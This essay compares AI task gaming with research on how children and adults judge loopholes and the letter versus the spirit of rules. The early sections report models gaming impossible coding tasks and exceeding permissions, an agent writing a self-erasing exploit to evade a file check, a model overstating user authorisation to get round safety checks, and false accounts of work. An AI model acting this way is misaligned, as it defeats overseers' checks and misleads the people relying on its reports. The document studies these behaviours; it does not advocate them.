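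They also varied how much reasoning the models could do before acting. If gaming is a mistake, more reasoning should reduce it, but if it is deliberate, more reasoning may help the model find a way to do it. All six models gamed more overall with a large reasoning budget than with a small one. For three of them the difference could be due to chance, and every model gamed less with more reasoning on at least one task. The two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning at all, which is evidence against the view that models game only after deliberating.

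### How often current models game their tasks

AI companies publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, that model gamed 37.5 per cent of a set of impossible coding problems, and 20 per cent when the prompt discouraged it. The 20 per cent is hard to explain by saying the model didn't know that people would object.

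OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what they had permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for public use, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. The test measured whether models overstep a limit, not whether they twist an instruction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings.

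*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the newest figures, from a benchmark of tasks with tempting shortcuts. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time overall, and hardly at all on almost every task. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated about 30 per cent of the time.

| Test | Model | Share of attempts gamed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
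| Impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% (37.5% when discouraged) | *Reward Hacking* |
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 37.5% (20% when discouraged) | *Reward Hacking* |
| Going beyond what the model may do | GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | OpenAI |
| Going beyond what the model may do | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 0% | OpenAI |
| Tasks with tempting shortcuts | Claude Opus 5.5 | About 30% | peralice |
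| Tasks with tempting shortcuts | Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | About 10% | peralice |

Only figures from the same test are comparable, but on each test the newer or stronger model games less. These results don't explain why the other models gamed more. OpenAI describes Astra as much better at understanding what users intend, which would fit the idea that earlier models had partly misunderstood. But training can also reduce gaming by changing what a model pursues, without improving its understanding of what users want.

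AI models still cheat on some long, hard tasks. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article on METR's 2026 report about frontier AI, reports that 16 per cent of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an AI agent clearly acted against the user's intention, and 25 of them combined overstepping with deception. One agent designed an exploit that would erase itself after running, to evade a check for altered files. Hiding the evidence suggests some awareness that someone would object, as it does when a child shoves a mess into a closet. The 25 cases don't show how common this is, though, because METR set out to collect cases of deliberate misbehavior.

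A few reports describe something closer to a child's loophole. The summary of the Mythos Preview card mentions "rationalizing around explicit constraints on narrow semantic grounds", which would also describe a child who eats gummy bears after being told not to eat M&M's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that Mythos 5.1 sometimes got round safety checks and broken permission controls by overstating what the user had authorised. These workarounds occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses Anthropic monitored, and they served the user's task rather than a separate goal of the model's.

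### Whether the knowledge affects what models do

Much of this evidence consists of models' own words, which may not describe what produced their behavior. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared models before and after training in step-by-step reasoning. After training, models more often mentioned facts that make gaming possible, such as being able to score well without knowing what the task was. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models thought about such facts more often or only wrote them down more often.

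METR's work offers a rough guide to when to trust a model's written reasoning. METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed to reason to use a clue, its written reasoning almost always contained enough for an automatic monitor to notice. By that standard, the reasoning behind a complicated exploit, such as code that counts how often a test has run, is fairly good evidence. The ring transcripts are weaker evidence, because handing over one ring takes hardly any reasoning. The guide may also be less useful for newer models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning.

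A model may also have knowledge that it doesn't use, like someone who knows the shop closes early on Sundays but sets out for it at five o'clock on a Sunday. Asking the model another question can't settle whether it uses the knowledge, because the answer would again show only what it knows when asked. To find out, one can change the situation so that the knowledge matters and see whether the model's behavior changes accordingly.

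Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts at a task with a tempting shortcut. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task belonged to a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it.

A model that saw nothing wrong with the shortcut would have had little reason to drop it. Fable 5.2 also gave false accounts of its work, claiming that its solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, where the difference mattered. The new line may have helped it correct an honest mistake by making clear what the task was for, but that wouldn't explain the false accounts. The results come from a couple of days' research, and the drop to 7 per cent was measured on only one task, so peralice rightly calls them very tentative.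 If they hold up, the surface view will be hard to defend for this model, though the case of Fable 5.1, released two months earlier, is less clear.

Interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a model, could provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. So far it has addressed a related question, whether a model thinks it is being tested and acts on that. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for signs of this inside Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts, and a judge scored whether those states were connected to a concrete choice. Awareness of a test was connected to something the model did in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

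Researchers would need to find that kind of link between knowledge and action for a user's intent. But as cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report that, in an earlier experiment, Anthropic altered the internal states of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to mention that it might be in a test. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave in situations designed to tempt it, so its awareness of being tested had probably been reducing its misbehaviour. However, a model can recognise a test without understanding what a particular user wants.

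## How children judge the letter and the spirit of a rule

In experiments, children as young as four excused a boy who broke the words of a rule while respecting its purpose. This is evidence against the explanation that children use loopholes because they think the letter of a rule is what counts. That explanation fits the best-known early theory of moral development, which is older than these experiments and describes young children as rigid about rules.

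### Piaget's theory and its critics

In 1932, the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget argued that children below the age of about nine or ten see rules as sacred and unchangeable, an outlook he called moral realism. Hardecker and Schmidt (2017) explain that, on this account, a rule's force comes mainly from adult authority. The child therefore doesn't see that people made the rule and could change it.

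Piaget also thought that young children judge an act by its outcome. Simply Psychology's *Piaget’s Theory of Moral Development* describes one of his stories, in which John accidentally breaks fifteen cups and Henry breaks one while stealing jam. A child who judges by the damage will think John is naughtier.

Such a child would pay little attention to the spirit of a rule, because a child who thinks a rule is simply part of the world has no reason to wonder what it is for, and one who looks only at the damage won't ask what anybody was trying to achieve.

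Later experiments suggest that Piaget underestimated young children. His stories described the damage plainly but left children to infer the motive. When one researcher showed the motive in pictures as well as words, even three-year-olds took it into account. In another experiment, seven-year-olds judged by consequences when they heard a story, but by intentions when they watched the same story on videotape.

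The psychologist Elliot Turiel objected that young children don't treat all rules alike. Moral rules, such as the one against hitting, protect people from harm or unfairness. Conventional rules, such as a dress code, hold only because a group has agreed on them. Three-year-olds say that hitting is wrong even if a teacher permits it, but they think people can agree to change a dress code. In *Children consider “who” and “what” when reasoning about rule changes*, Guo, Li and Zhao report that Chinese children aged four to seven considered who had made a rule when they reasoned about changing it.

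Four-year-olds may see fewer kinds of violations as moral than Turiel supposed. DeJong (2026) reports on two Michigan State University studies in which four-year-olds did not clearly treat unfairness as a moral violation unless the researchers pointed out the harm.

### Six books from the library

Telling moral rules from conventional ones is a step towards understanding what rules are for, but it doesn't show that children can tell which of two people who broke the same rule also defeated its purpose. Adults make this distinction easily. For example, a ban on motorised vehicles in a park covers a remote-controlled toy car, but few people would want to fine the car's owner, because the ban is presumably about safety or noise.

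*The Intuitive Jurisprudence of Punishment* (Bregant, 2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, describes four experiments on whether children do the same. Bregant, Wellbery and Shaw published this research as a journal article in 2019. The experiments tested whether children consider the aims of the person who made a rule, whereas earlier studies had tested whether they consider the motives of the person who breaks it. A driver who cuts across the park to get someone to hospital, for example, has a good motive, but it has nothing to do with why the park bans cars.

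In the first experiment, 76 children aged 4 to 10 watched a video about a library where each child may take home only four books. The narrator explains that more than four won't fit in a backpack, so children lose them or get them dirty. Anyone who takes more has to stay inside at recess. A boy called Timmy takes six, four for himself and two for a friend who is home sick. About half of the participants also heard that Timmy had brought an extra-big backpack with room for all the books.

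Timmy breaks the letter of the rule in both versions of the story, but in the version with the big backpack he doesn't defeat its purpose. Every child who heard the version without the big backpack said he should miss recess. Of the 37 who heard the version with it, only one (2.7 per cent) said he should, although 34 (91.9 per cent) agreed that he had broken the rule. So most of the children who excused Timmy still thought he had broken the rule.

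Results this lopsided are unusual in research with young children, and the story probably contributed to them. It stated the concern behind the rule and then mentioned a backpack that resolved it. Timmy was also doing a favour for a sick friend, which would make anyone more inclined to forgive him, although he did the same favour in the version where every child wanted to punish him.

The children may have assumed that the books got dirty in one version and stayed clean in the other, and judged Timmy by the damage, as Piaget would have expected. In the second experiment, with 65 children, Timmy slips by a puddle in both versions and the books stay clean, by luck in one and because of the backpack in the other. The difference remained, and among children who were certain that he had broken the rule, disapproval averaged 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 3 without a big backpack and 0.4 with one.

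The backpack might also have made Timmy look careful, and children may simply like careful people. So in the third experiment, 99 children heard about the same act, and only the reason for the rule differed. Some heard the original reason. Others heard that if children take too many books home, there might not be enough left for everyone else. Bregant reasons that Timmy respects this second purpose because two of his six books go to another child. Again, every child would punish him in the first case and almost none in the second. This experiment was also slightly harder for the children, since nobody told them that the sick friend counted as part of "everyone else".

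The fourth experiment replaced the library setting with a family's rule about dessert. Timmy's parents want him to be healthy, so he may have dessert only on dessert night, which comes once a week. The night after dessert night, he eats dessert at a friend's house. In one version, he had also eaten ice cream the night before. In the other, he had skipped it, so he still has only one dessert that week. In both versions, he is neither careful nor careless, and he isn't doing anyone a favour.

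| Story | Would punish Timmy if he defeats the purpose | Would punish Timmy if he respects the purpose | Agree he broke the rule, though he respects the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library, with or without a big backpack | 100% | 2.7% | 91.9% |
| Library, with two different reasons for the rule | 100% | 4.1% | 93.9% |
| Dessert | 78.8% | 41.5% | 64.2% |

The gap in punishment shrank from about 97 percentage points to 37. Bregant suggests that children were less forgiving because Timmy had no kind motive, and less sure that he had broken the rule because it might not apply at a friend's house. Older children were also less sure than younger ones that a boy who had skipped his first dessert had broken the rule. They may have interpreted the rule by its purpose, as a limit of one dessert a week. But even among children who were certain that Timmy had broken the rule, average disapproval was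 higher when he had eaten two desserts (2.4) than when he had eaten one (1.6).

Older children drew the distinction more sharply. In the first two experiments, they were harsher than younger children when Timmy defeated the rule's purpose and more lenient when he respected it, so they were not simply stricter or softer overall. With the dessert rule, only the leniency seemed to grow with age, and that trend was weak enough to be due to chance. The youngest children were also noticeably easier on Timmy in the puddle experiment, where they knew that the books were safe. This partly fits what Piaget described, because the good outcome seems to have softened their judgment.

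The four experiments don't rule out another explanation: the children may have judged how much harm Timmy risked, without thinking about what the teachers or parents wanted. Even without a rule, six loose books might get dirty, and two desserts are less healthy than one. The puddle story made the outcomes equal, but the risks still differed.

A rule whose purpose doesn't matter to children would distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose the librarian limits everyone to four books because she likes her shelves to look full. Timmy takes six and fills the gap with two of his own. If children excuse him, they must be considering what the librarian wants, because empty shelves hurt nobody.

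### The case the experiments leave out

Timmy breaks the letter of the rule in every version, so he never uses a loophole. To use one, he would have to stay within the four-book limit and still overload his backpack, for example by choosing four heavy atlases.

| | Respects the purpose | Defeats the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps to the words** | Takes four books that fit in his backpack | Takes four atlases that don't fit (a loophole) |
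| **Breaks the words** | Takes six books in an extra-big backpack | Takes six books that don't fit |

The library experiments compared only the two cases in the bottom row. Bregant acknowledges this and gives an example of a missing case, in which a child annoys another by putting their hands in the other's face and saying "I'm not touching you." Without such a case, the experiments can't show how much weight children give to the words of a rule. If children care only about the purpose, they should judge the atlases as harshly as six loose books, but if breaking the words also matters to them, they should judge the boy with the atlases less harshly. Bregant tested this kind of case on adults but not on children.

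The closest evidence from children comes from *Learning Loopholes*, which reports that they expect a loophole to bring slightly less trouble than a refusal. This suggests that they give the wording some weight. But those children were predicting how a parent would react, and a child can expect a punishment without thinking it is deserved. Bregant asked whether Timmy *should* miss recess.

A simple game gives a better idea of what children themselves object to. In *Preschoolers understand the normativity of cooperatively structured competition* (2016), Schmidt, Hardecker and Tomasello had 48 German children, aged three and five, play against a hand puppet called Max. Each player had a tower of disks, and whoever built the higher one would win stickers. Players could take one disk if they rolled a one and two if they rolled a two.

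In one round, Max rolled a two, took two disks and put them on the child's tower. He took the right number of disks but defeated the point of a competitive game, which is that each side tries to win. The philosopher Bernard Suits called such a player a "trifler".

A quarter of the three-year-olds and a third of the five-year-olds objected on Max's behalf, for instance by telling him to put the disks on his own tower. Almost none did this when he played to win. Max was helping the children, so they risked losing their stickers by objecting. In another round, Max helped the child and also took one disk too many, and the five-year-olds complained more about the help than about the extra disk.

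So some preschoolers do care about the point of an activity even when a player obeys its rules. But these children were a minority, and they may have been correcting Max rather than blaming him. In a warm-up, he had held a pencil upside down so that the children could correct him. Max also gained nothing from his odd move, whereas a child who uses a loophole usually gains something.

### Whether children work out the purpose for themselves

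The experimenter had told the children that Max would try to build the higher tower, and Bregant's narrator had likewise explained the four-book limit. But adults often give children rules without reasons, and Bregant notes that the experiments don't show whether children infer a rule's purpose without prompting, or how they infer it. No published study seems to have tested this directly, but several come close.

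In *Cheat to win*, Marlow, Kelsey and Vaish (2023) studied how five- and seven-year-olds judge breaking a rule when it helps the rule-breaker and when it doesn't. The children watched videos of a race in which runners had to start inside a box taped on the ground. One runner started behind the box, which put her at a disadvantage. Another started in front of it and got a head start. The children said who had played more fairly, whom they liked more and whether anyone had cheated. They then shared three flowers between the two runners, so one had to get more.

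Both age groups judged the player with the head start more harshly and gave more flowers to the other player, according to *Study* (2023), a University of Virginia news article about the research. The article mentions no explanation of what the box was for, so the children may have worked out for themselves that it keeps the race fair. Or they may just have disliked seeing someone gain by breaking a rule, which doesn't require thinking about why the rule exists.

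The seven-year-olds distinguished the two players more readily than the five-year-olds did. They tended to explain their answers in terms of cheating, fairness and unfair advantage, while the younger children more often said someone had broken a rule. The five-year-olds may have had trouble because a starting box is there to make the game fair. If four-year-olds don't readily see what is wrong with unfairness, some five-year-olds may not see why a rule would prevent it.

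Young children can also insist on a norm when it no longer serves any purpose. In *Preschoolers, but not adults, treat instrumental norms as categorical imperatives*, Dahl and Schmidt (2017) asked 69 children aged three to five about people who did practical tasks the wrong way. In one story, John hits a nail with a sponge although he has a hammer. Sometimes the children heard that he wanted the nail to go into the wood, and sometimes that he didn't.

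The advice to use a hammer is pointless for someone who doesn't want to drive in a nail. Undergraduates recognized this in similar stories written for adults, such as one about a person who watches television instead of training for a race. When the person didn't care about the result, 97 per cent said the action was okay, compared with 30 per cent when the person did. The children's answers barely depended on whether John wanted the nail in the wood, although they could usually say correctly whether he did. Overall, they said actions like his were not okay about 69 per cent of the time.

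This looks like Piaget's moral realism, and it seems to conflict with the leniency that children of similar ages showed Timmy. But the children in Bregant's study heard a rule together with its reason, while those who heard about John had to work out for themselves that the reason for using a hammer had disappeared. Their most common explanation was that the action failed, so they may also have taken "Is it okay?" to mean "Does it work?" John's wishes did make some difference. Of the children who said that actions like his were not okay, 46 per cent called them "really, really bad" when the person had the goal, compared with 26 per cent when the person lacked it.

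An adult's instruction may also make children's behaviour less flexible. Hardecker, Buryn-Weitzel and Tomasello (2019) had pairs of five-year-olds play a game and divide what they won. An adult told some pairs to share equally, while other pairs agreed to do so themselves or did so without any rule. Each child then played with a new partner who was needier or worked harder, and who arguably deserved more than half. The children instructed by the adult shared less with this partner than the other children did. If the point of sharing equally is to be fair, they may have followed the letter of the instruction after it had stopped serving its spirit. They were using a loophole only if they realised this.

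Together, the experiments suggest that by about age four, many children can apply a rule's purpose if an adult tells them what it is. They also suggest that working out the purpose on their own is harder for children, and that this ability may improve a good deal between five and seven. Children start using loopholes at about the same age, so the two developments could be related.

To recognise someone else's loophole, a child also has to consider what that person knew. Marlow, Strelan and Mulvey (2025), in *Advantage and forgiveness*, told 181 children aged 4 to 10 about characters who broke a rule either knowingly or unknowingly. Children who did better on a false-belief test judged the unknowing breaches less severely. Understanding false beliefs should also help children tell a loophole from an honest misunderstanding, though the characters in these stories broke the rule outright rather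 than using a loophole.

### Judging others and acting oneself

Most children who use loopholes are old enough to judge other people by the spirit of a rule, at least when they know what the rule is for. Ullman's son was five when he laid the tablet on the table. If he had heard about Timmy's big backpack, he would probably have let Timmy off, as nearly all the children in Bregant's study did.

However, it is easier to excuse someone who breaks the letter of a rule but respects its spirit than to condemn someone who obeys the letter but defeats the spirit. Bregant's children used the purpose of the rule in Timmy's favour, but a child could appeal to whichever of the letter or the spirit gets someone out of trouble. There is less evidence that children hold people to the spirit of a rule when they have obeyed its letter. That evidence is mainly the trouble children expect for loopholes and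 the objections some of them made to Max.

Even children who hold others to the spirit of a rule may not follow it themselves. *Children passively allow other’s rule violations in cooperative situations* cites an earlier study in which 70 to 90 per cent of six- and seven-year-olds cheated in a peeking game when they were alone. In the newer experiments, seven-year-olds played alongside an adult. They rarely broke the rules, which suggests that they understood them, but they often failed to report the adult's violations. Whether children follow rules and report violations seems to depend on who is present as well as on what they think is right.

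A loophole is therefore poor evidence that a child doesn't know or care what a rule is for. Ullman's son could have believed that children should do what their parents mean, and expected it of his friends, but wanted the next video more. Likewise, a child's sensible judgment about Timmy doesn't predict what that child will do with a tablet. In Choi and colleagues' ring test, some language models showed a similar gap between what they could say and what they did.

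No published study seems to have compared how children judge loopholes with whether the same children use them. An experimenter could tell children the four-book rule and the reason for it, then ask what should happen to a boy who takes four atlases. A week later, the same children could take ordinary backpacks to a library with the same rule and some appealing, heavy atlases. Any who had wanted the boy to miss recess but then took four atlases themselves would have knowingly defeated the purpose of a rule they had held someone else to.

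## How adults judge and punish loopholes

Adults usually decide what happens to a child who uses a loophole, and they also use loopholes on one another. Their reactions matter for the comparison with AI because the social penalty may be what stops people from exploiting most of the gaps they notice. The findings seem contradictory at first, because adults in some studies expect a loophole to bring a lighter penalty than a refusal, while adults in others blame or even fine people who kept to the letter of a rule.

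### What adults expect for a child

In 2021, Bridgers and colleagues gave 55 American adults nine short stories each, three ending in compliance, three in refusal and three in a loophole. The adults used four-point scales to rate how much trouble the child would get into, how upset the parent would be and how funny the parent would find it.

The adults expected a loophole to cause 0.65 points less trouble than a refusal and to upset the parent less by about the same amount. They also expected it to amuse the parent more than either refusal or compliance. Children in the later experiment expected a difference in trouble of 0.4 points on a scale of the same length. Adults may therefore expect loopholes to reduce trouble slightly more than children do, though the two groups didn't judge exactly the same stories.

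The request also affected how much trouble adults expected. They expected more for the child who took only the dog outside than for a child who openly finished the popcorn after a parent had said not to. A loophole may reduce the penalty, but the penalty still depends heavily on how dangerous the act is.

These adults were predicting how a parent would react, and real parents may let a loophole go unpunished. One parent in the survey felt unable to really punish the child because "people do it all the time."

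Bridgers and colleagues also suspected that some loopholes would get a child into more trouble than disobeying. For example, if a parent tells a boy to stop hitting his sister and he starts kicking her instead, he might get into more trouble than if he had kept hitting her.

### Loopholes between adults

Bridgers and colleagues reported three studies of adults in a 2025 paper. In the first, they found that loopholes are widespread and that people use them mostly with equals or with those who have power over them. In the second, they found that people reliably distinguish loopholes from compliance and refusal.

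The first result fits the third study, in which people expected loopholes most when goals conflicted and refusing had negative consequences. A manager can refuse an assistant's unwanted request, but an assistant who refuses a manager may face consequences. However, managers also give more instructions than they receive, so assistants have more opportunities to find loopholes. Researchers would have to compare the rate of loopholes per request to show that power itself makes the difference.

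### When a loophole stops helping

Omar is bouncing a basketball in the kitchen when his housemate says, "Hey, no bouncing balls in the kitchen." Omar goes into the living room and bounces it there. Finn takes a package from a neighbour's porch, and his friend says, "Put that package back." Finn puts it back and takes a different package home.

Both men swap the forbidden thing for something very like it. In *Skirting the Sacred*, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) tested whether this trick works as well for Finn as for Omar. Of 360 American adults, half read 12 neutral stories like Omar's, and half read 12 moral stories like Finn's, which involved wrongs such as harm, cheating or betrayal. All the characters were adults. Each participant read four stories that ended in compliance, four in refusal and four in a loophole, and rated the consequences from 0 to 10.

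| Difference in average rating | Neutral stories | Moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble: loophole above compliance | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Trouble: loophole below refusal | 1.1 | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Upset: loophole below refusal | 1.3 | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Funniness: loophole above refusal | 1.1 | 0.1 (could be chance) |

In the neutral stories, using a loophole brought about 1.1 points less trouble than refusing. That is about a fifth of the difference between refusing and complying, close to the proportion that children gave. In the moral stories, a loophole brought only 0.25 points less trouble than refusing, which isn't reliably more than zero. Refusing brought about 1.1 points more trouble in the moral stories than in the neutral ones, but using a loophole brought 2.0 points more.

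People may be more lenient with Omar because he can claim he misunderstood and Finn can't, but Parece and colleagues doubt that anyone would believe either of them. They give the example of a teenager whose mother, tired of loud music, snaps "put some headphones on!" The teenager puts headphones on and keeps playing the music out loud. Nobody would think the teenager was confused, yet people treat this kind of loophole more leniently than defiance. If they are right, plausible deniability can't explain much of the leniency. But they didn't ask participants how believable the excuses were, and a housemate who wants to avoid an argument may accept an excuse without believing it.

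The amount of harm might explain the result better. When Omar moves to the living room, his housemate at least no longer has a basketball in the kitchen, but when Finn swaps packages, the neighbour is still missing one. The penalty in the neutral stories may be lower partly because the loophole gives the other person some of what they wanted. Parece and colleagues think a difference in harm may explain the result but have not tested this. Researchers could test it with a neutral loophole that gives the other person nothing and a moral one that undoes half the damage.

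Parece and colleagues had expected some loopholes to be worse than refusal. In their example, a man who has discovered his wife's affair tells her, "I want you to stop seeing Bill." She leaves Bill and starts an affair with Ted. To test whether people would judge this sort of loophole more harshly than refusal, they showed another 150 adults the two responses side by side and asked which would cause more trouble.

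Most people still chose the refusal as the worse act, even in the moral stories. The published estimates imply that they chose the loophole about 15 per cent of the time in the neutral stories and 32 per cent of the time in the moral ones. The analysis treated each person's answers as if they came from different people, so the result is less certain than the reported statistics suggest.

The two experiments are compatible. Participants in the second had to choose, so a preference that barely shows in ratings could decide many of their answers. Parece and colleagues also suggest that refusal may already be about as bad as such behaviour can get, leaving little room for a loophole to be worse.

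Participants in both experiments predicted how the other person in the story would react. A later version of *Skirting the Sacred* adds a third experiment, in which 453 participants judged whether loopholes are blameworthy, permissible and offensive. The moral setting again affected how people judged loopholes compared with refusals, which suggests that the pattern isn't limited to predictions of trouble.

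### Parking within the letter of the law

Unlike a housemate who is annoyed at Omar, a traffic officer has to decide whether someone technically broke a rule. Psychologists have therefore used traffic and parking laws to study how people weigh the letter of a law against its spirit.

*The letter versus the spirit of the law* (Garcia, Chen and Gordon, 2014) first looked at people who break the letter of the law. In one study, 81 adults imagined driving on a road with a 55 mile-per-hour limit. Of those who imagined driving at 57, three-quarters said it was illegal, but none thought they should get a ticket. Of those who imagined driving at 87 miles per hour, 88 per cent thought they should get one. In a second study, 61 people imagined that they had parked over a painted line. If the car stuck out into another parking space, 97 per cent accepted a ticket, compared with 52 per cent if it stuck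 out towards a wall.

The fourth study included something close to a loophole. In its scenario, a university lets any car with a disabled driver's licence plate use certain spaces, so that disabled people can park close by. Half of the 60 participants imagined being disabled but having borrowed a friend's car without the plate. The others imagined having the plate but not being disabled.

| Participants who said that their parking | Disabled, no plate | Plate, not disabled |
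|---|---|---|
| Was illegal | 83% | 23% |
| Went against the law's intention | 37% | 80% |
| Deserved a ticket | 57% | 33% |

Only 30 people were in the group with the plate. Ten of them thought they deserved a ticket, although the wording of the law allowed what they had done. Seven called the parking illegal, so at least three thought they deserved a ticket for parking they did not call illegal.

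Garcia and colleagues conclude that people judging culpability give more weight to the spirit of a law than to its letter. Their speeding and parking results fit that conclusion, but this study supports it less strongly. More people would ticket the disabled driver who violated the letter of the law than the driver who violated its spirit, although the difference could be due to chance.

Participants were also judging themselves, and people may be kinder to themselves than to others, as the sellers in the used-car story were when judging their own paltering. Garcia and colleagues found no sign of this in a separate study of 122 people. But its stories were about a speeding driver, a taxpayer who left out some income and an angler who caught too many fish, all of whom had broken the letter of the law.

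In a final study, 40 people watched a news report about a man in Georgia who had shot and killed an elderly stranger with Alzheimer's disease outside his home. The local sheriff thought the state's "stand-your-ground" law might protect him. People who thought the shooting violated the law's intent also tended to find the man more culpable. The correlation doesn't show which judgment came first. Someone already appalled by the shooting might have concluded that no sensible law could have been meant to allow it.

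Bregant asked 161 adults about another driver, Susan, who uses a reserved parking space at a busy science museum. A city ordinance reserves these spaces for "city residents who have limited mobility, who are pregnant, or who have small children" and sets a fine of up to $200. One group read that Susan was from out of town and alone, so she violated both the letter and the spirit of the ordinance. Another read that she was from out of town but had a toddler and a baby with her. A third read that she was a resident who was newly pregnant, had no symptoms, and could easily have walked from farther away.

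| | From out of town, alone | From out of town, two small children | Resident, newly pregnant, no symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the words? | No | No | Yes |
| Fits the purpose? | No | Yes | No |
| Agreement that she broke the ordinance (midpoint 3) | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Average fine | $116 | $60 | $49 |
| Participants who chose no fine | 5% | 36% | 43% |

More than half of the participants would fine the pregnant resident, even though she met every condition in the ordinance. But their average fine for her was less than half that for the driver who broke both the letter and the spirit of the rule. By this measure, following the letter of the rule helped her far more than it helped Omar.

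But the pregnant resident is a doubtful example of someone defeating a law's purpose. The ordinance mentions pregnant women, so some participants may have thought the space was meant for her whether or not she had symptoms. Bregant gave participants some background but let them decide what the ordinance was for, so it is impossible to tell how much of the lower fine came from people being lenient because she followed the ordinance's wording and how much came from people who thought she had done nothing wrong.

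The mother from out of town received about the same fine as the pregnant resident, and the small difference could be chance. In this story, respecting either the letter or the spirit roughly halved the fine, which is another reason to be cautious about saying that adults care mainly about the spirit.

### Keeping the law and still doing wrong

Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) explains a study of how people in 15 countries decide whether someone has broken a rule. It uses the example of a country that bans drivers with any trace of alcohol on their breath, to prevent accidents. One driver fails the breath test after using a mouthwash that contains alcohol, while another has taken ecstasy and passes.

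*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, 2022) found that people relied mainly on the letter of the law. Its spirit had a smaller influence, which varied a good deal between countries. So people would tend to say that the driver who used mouthwash had broken this law and the driver on ecstasy had not.

The results were reversed when people were asked who deserved blame. According to Parece and colleagues' summary, people blamed those who broke the spirit of a law but kept to its letter, and did not blame those who broke only the letter.

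This is consistent because whether someone broke a rule and whether they did something wrong are different questions, which people often answer separately. Someone who breaks a promise to help a friend move house has usually broken no law, but the friend can still be angry. The driver on ecstasy obeyed the alcohol law but put other people in the kind of danger it was meant to prevent.

People also have a practical reason to rely on a law's wording when deciding whether someone broke it. Hannikainen and colleagues had pairs of players judge rule violations without communicating, and gave them an incentive to reach the same answer. This made them rely more on the rule's literal meaning. A player can't tell whether a stranger shares their moral views, but both can read the rule. Kevin Tobia, one of the researchers, told Georgetown Law that the text can make it easier to reach a conclusion when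 people have different points of view.

Garcia and colleagues also point out that lawmakers write rules that officers can check. A traffic officer can see a licence plate from across the car park, but would have to question or examine drivers to find out whether they are disabled. Some drivers who have a valid plate but no real need will therefore be able to exploit the rules.

Lawyers relied on a rule's wording even more than other people did. According to Universiteit Leiden's *Research* (2022), they did so even when this conflicted with their own moral judgment of what the person had done. Lawyers may be better at separating whether someone broke a rule from whether they acted wrongly, either because of their training or because people who can do this are more likely to become lawyers.

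Judges don't always apply a law literally. In 2019, Ireland's High Court ruled that an Australian could not become a citizen because the law required a year of "continuous residence," which the court interpreted as ruling out even a day trip abroad. The Court of Appeal called this reading "overly literal" and allowed up to six weeks of foreign travel.

Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues (2023) open *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* with that case. They wanted to know whether people who depart from the words of a rule are thinking about what the rule-maker wanted or what they themselves think is right. Most earlier studies couldn't distinguish the two, because their rules had decent purposes such as safety.

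So they invented some rules with evil purposes. In one story, a nuclear power plant puts up a sign reading "Access for trained personnel only." Its managers want either to prevent accidents or to hide cruel radiation experiments. A research assistant who has completed the training but forgotten it follows the wording of the rule but defeats the purpose of preventing accidents. If the managers want to hide the experiments, a human rights activist can defeat that purpose while still following the wording, by taking the training to get inside.

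The researchers asked 127 students in Ireland to rate, from 1 to 7, whether people in stories like these had broken the rule. The average rating was 4.0, the midpoint, for people who followed the rule's wording but defeated its good purpose. It was 2.3 when the purpose they defeated was evil, which was not reliably higher than the rating for people who respected both the wording and the evil purpose. The students' own disapproval accounted for the difference. They seemed to care about the rule-maker's aim only when they approved of it.

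This helps explain why people admire some loopholes. A reader who sides with the marchers in 1917 is unlikely to blame the Cossacks for keeping their horses still, although their officers would have been furious. Folktales about tricking an evil spirit with its own words also depend on an audience that doesn't share the spirit's aims.

Disapproval can also affect how strictly people apply the words of a rule. Flanagan and colleagues gave 168 other students stories such as one about a city that bans dogs from restaurants because diners complain about unruly pets. A blind man brings a well-behaved guide dog. Students were much more likely to say that someone like him had broken the rule if he had also been cruel to the dog by keeping it in an uncomfortable carrier after an operation, although the cruelty had nothing to do with the ban. Their ratings rose from 2.6 to 4.4.

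The same kind of information made little difference when someone had obeyed the words of a rule but defeated its purpose, for instance by bringing a misbehaving monkey where dogs were banned. The ratings were 3.1 for a decent owner and 3.5 for a blameworthy one, a difference that could be due to chance. In a third study, 213 people answered separate questions about whether the person had broken the rule and whether they had behaved badly. When someone had defeated only the purpose, the two answers were almost unrelated, so a participant could think very badly of the monkey's owner without concluding that the owner had broken the rule.

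Even so, when someone kept to a rule's words but defeated its good purpose, participants' ratings were well above the bottom of the scale, so they didn't fully clear that person of breaking the rule. Many seem to have been torn, much like those who judged the pregnant resident.

Time to think also affects these judgments. In another of the six experiments, Flanagan and colleagues gave some people only four seconds to answer and made others wait. Those who had to hurry departed from the literal wording more often than those who had to wait. If this holds at home, a father who has just seen the tablet on the table will be more likely to think his son disobeyed him than he will be an hour later.

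### Why loopholes seem both excused and blamed

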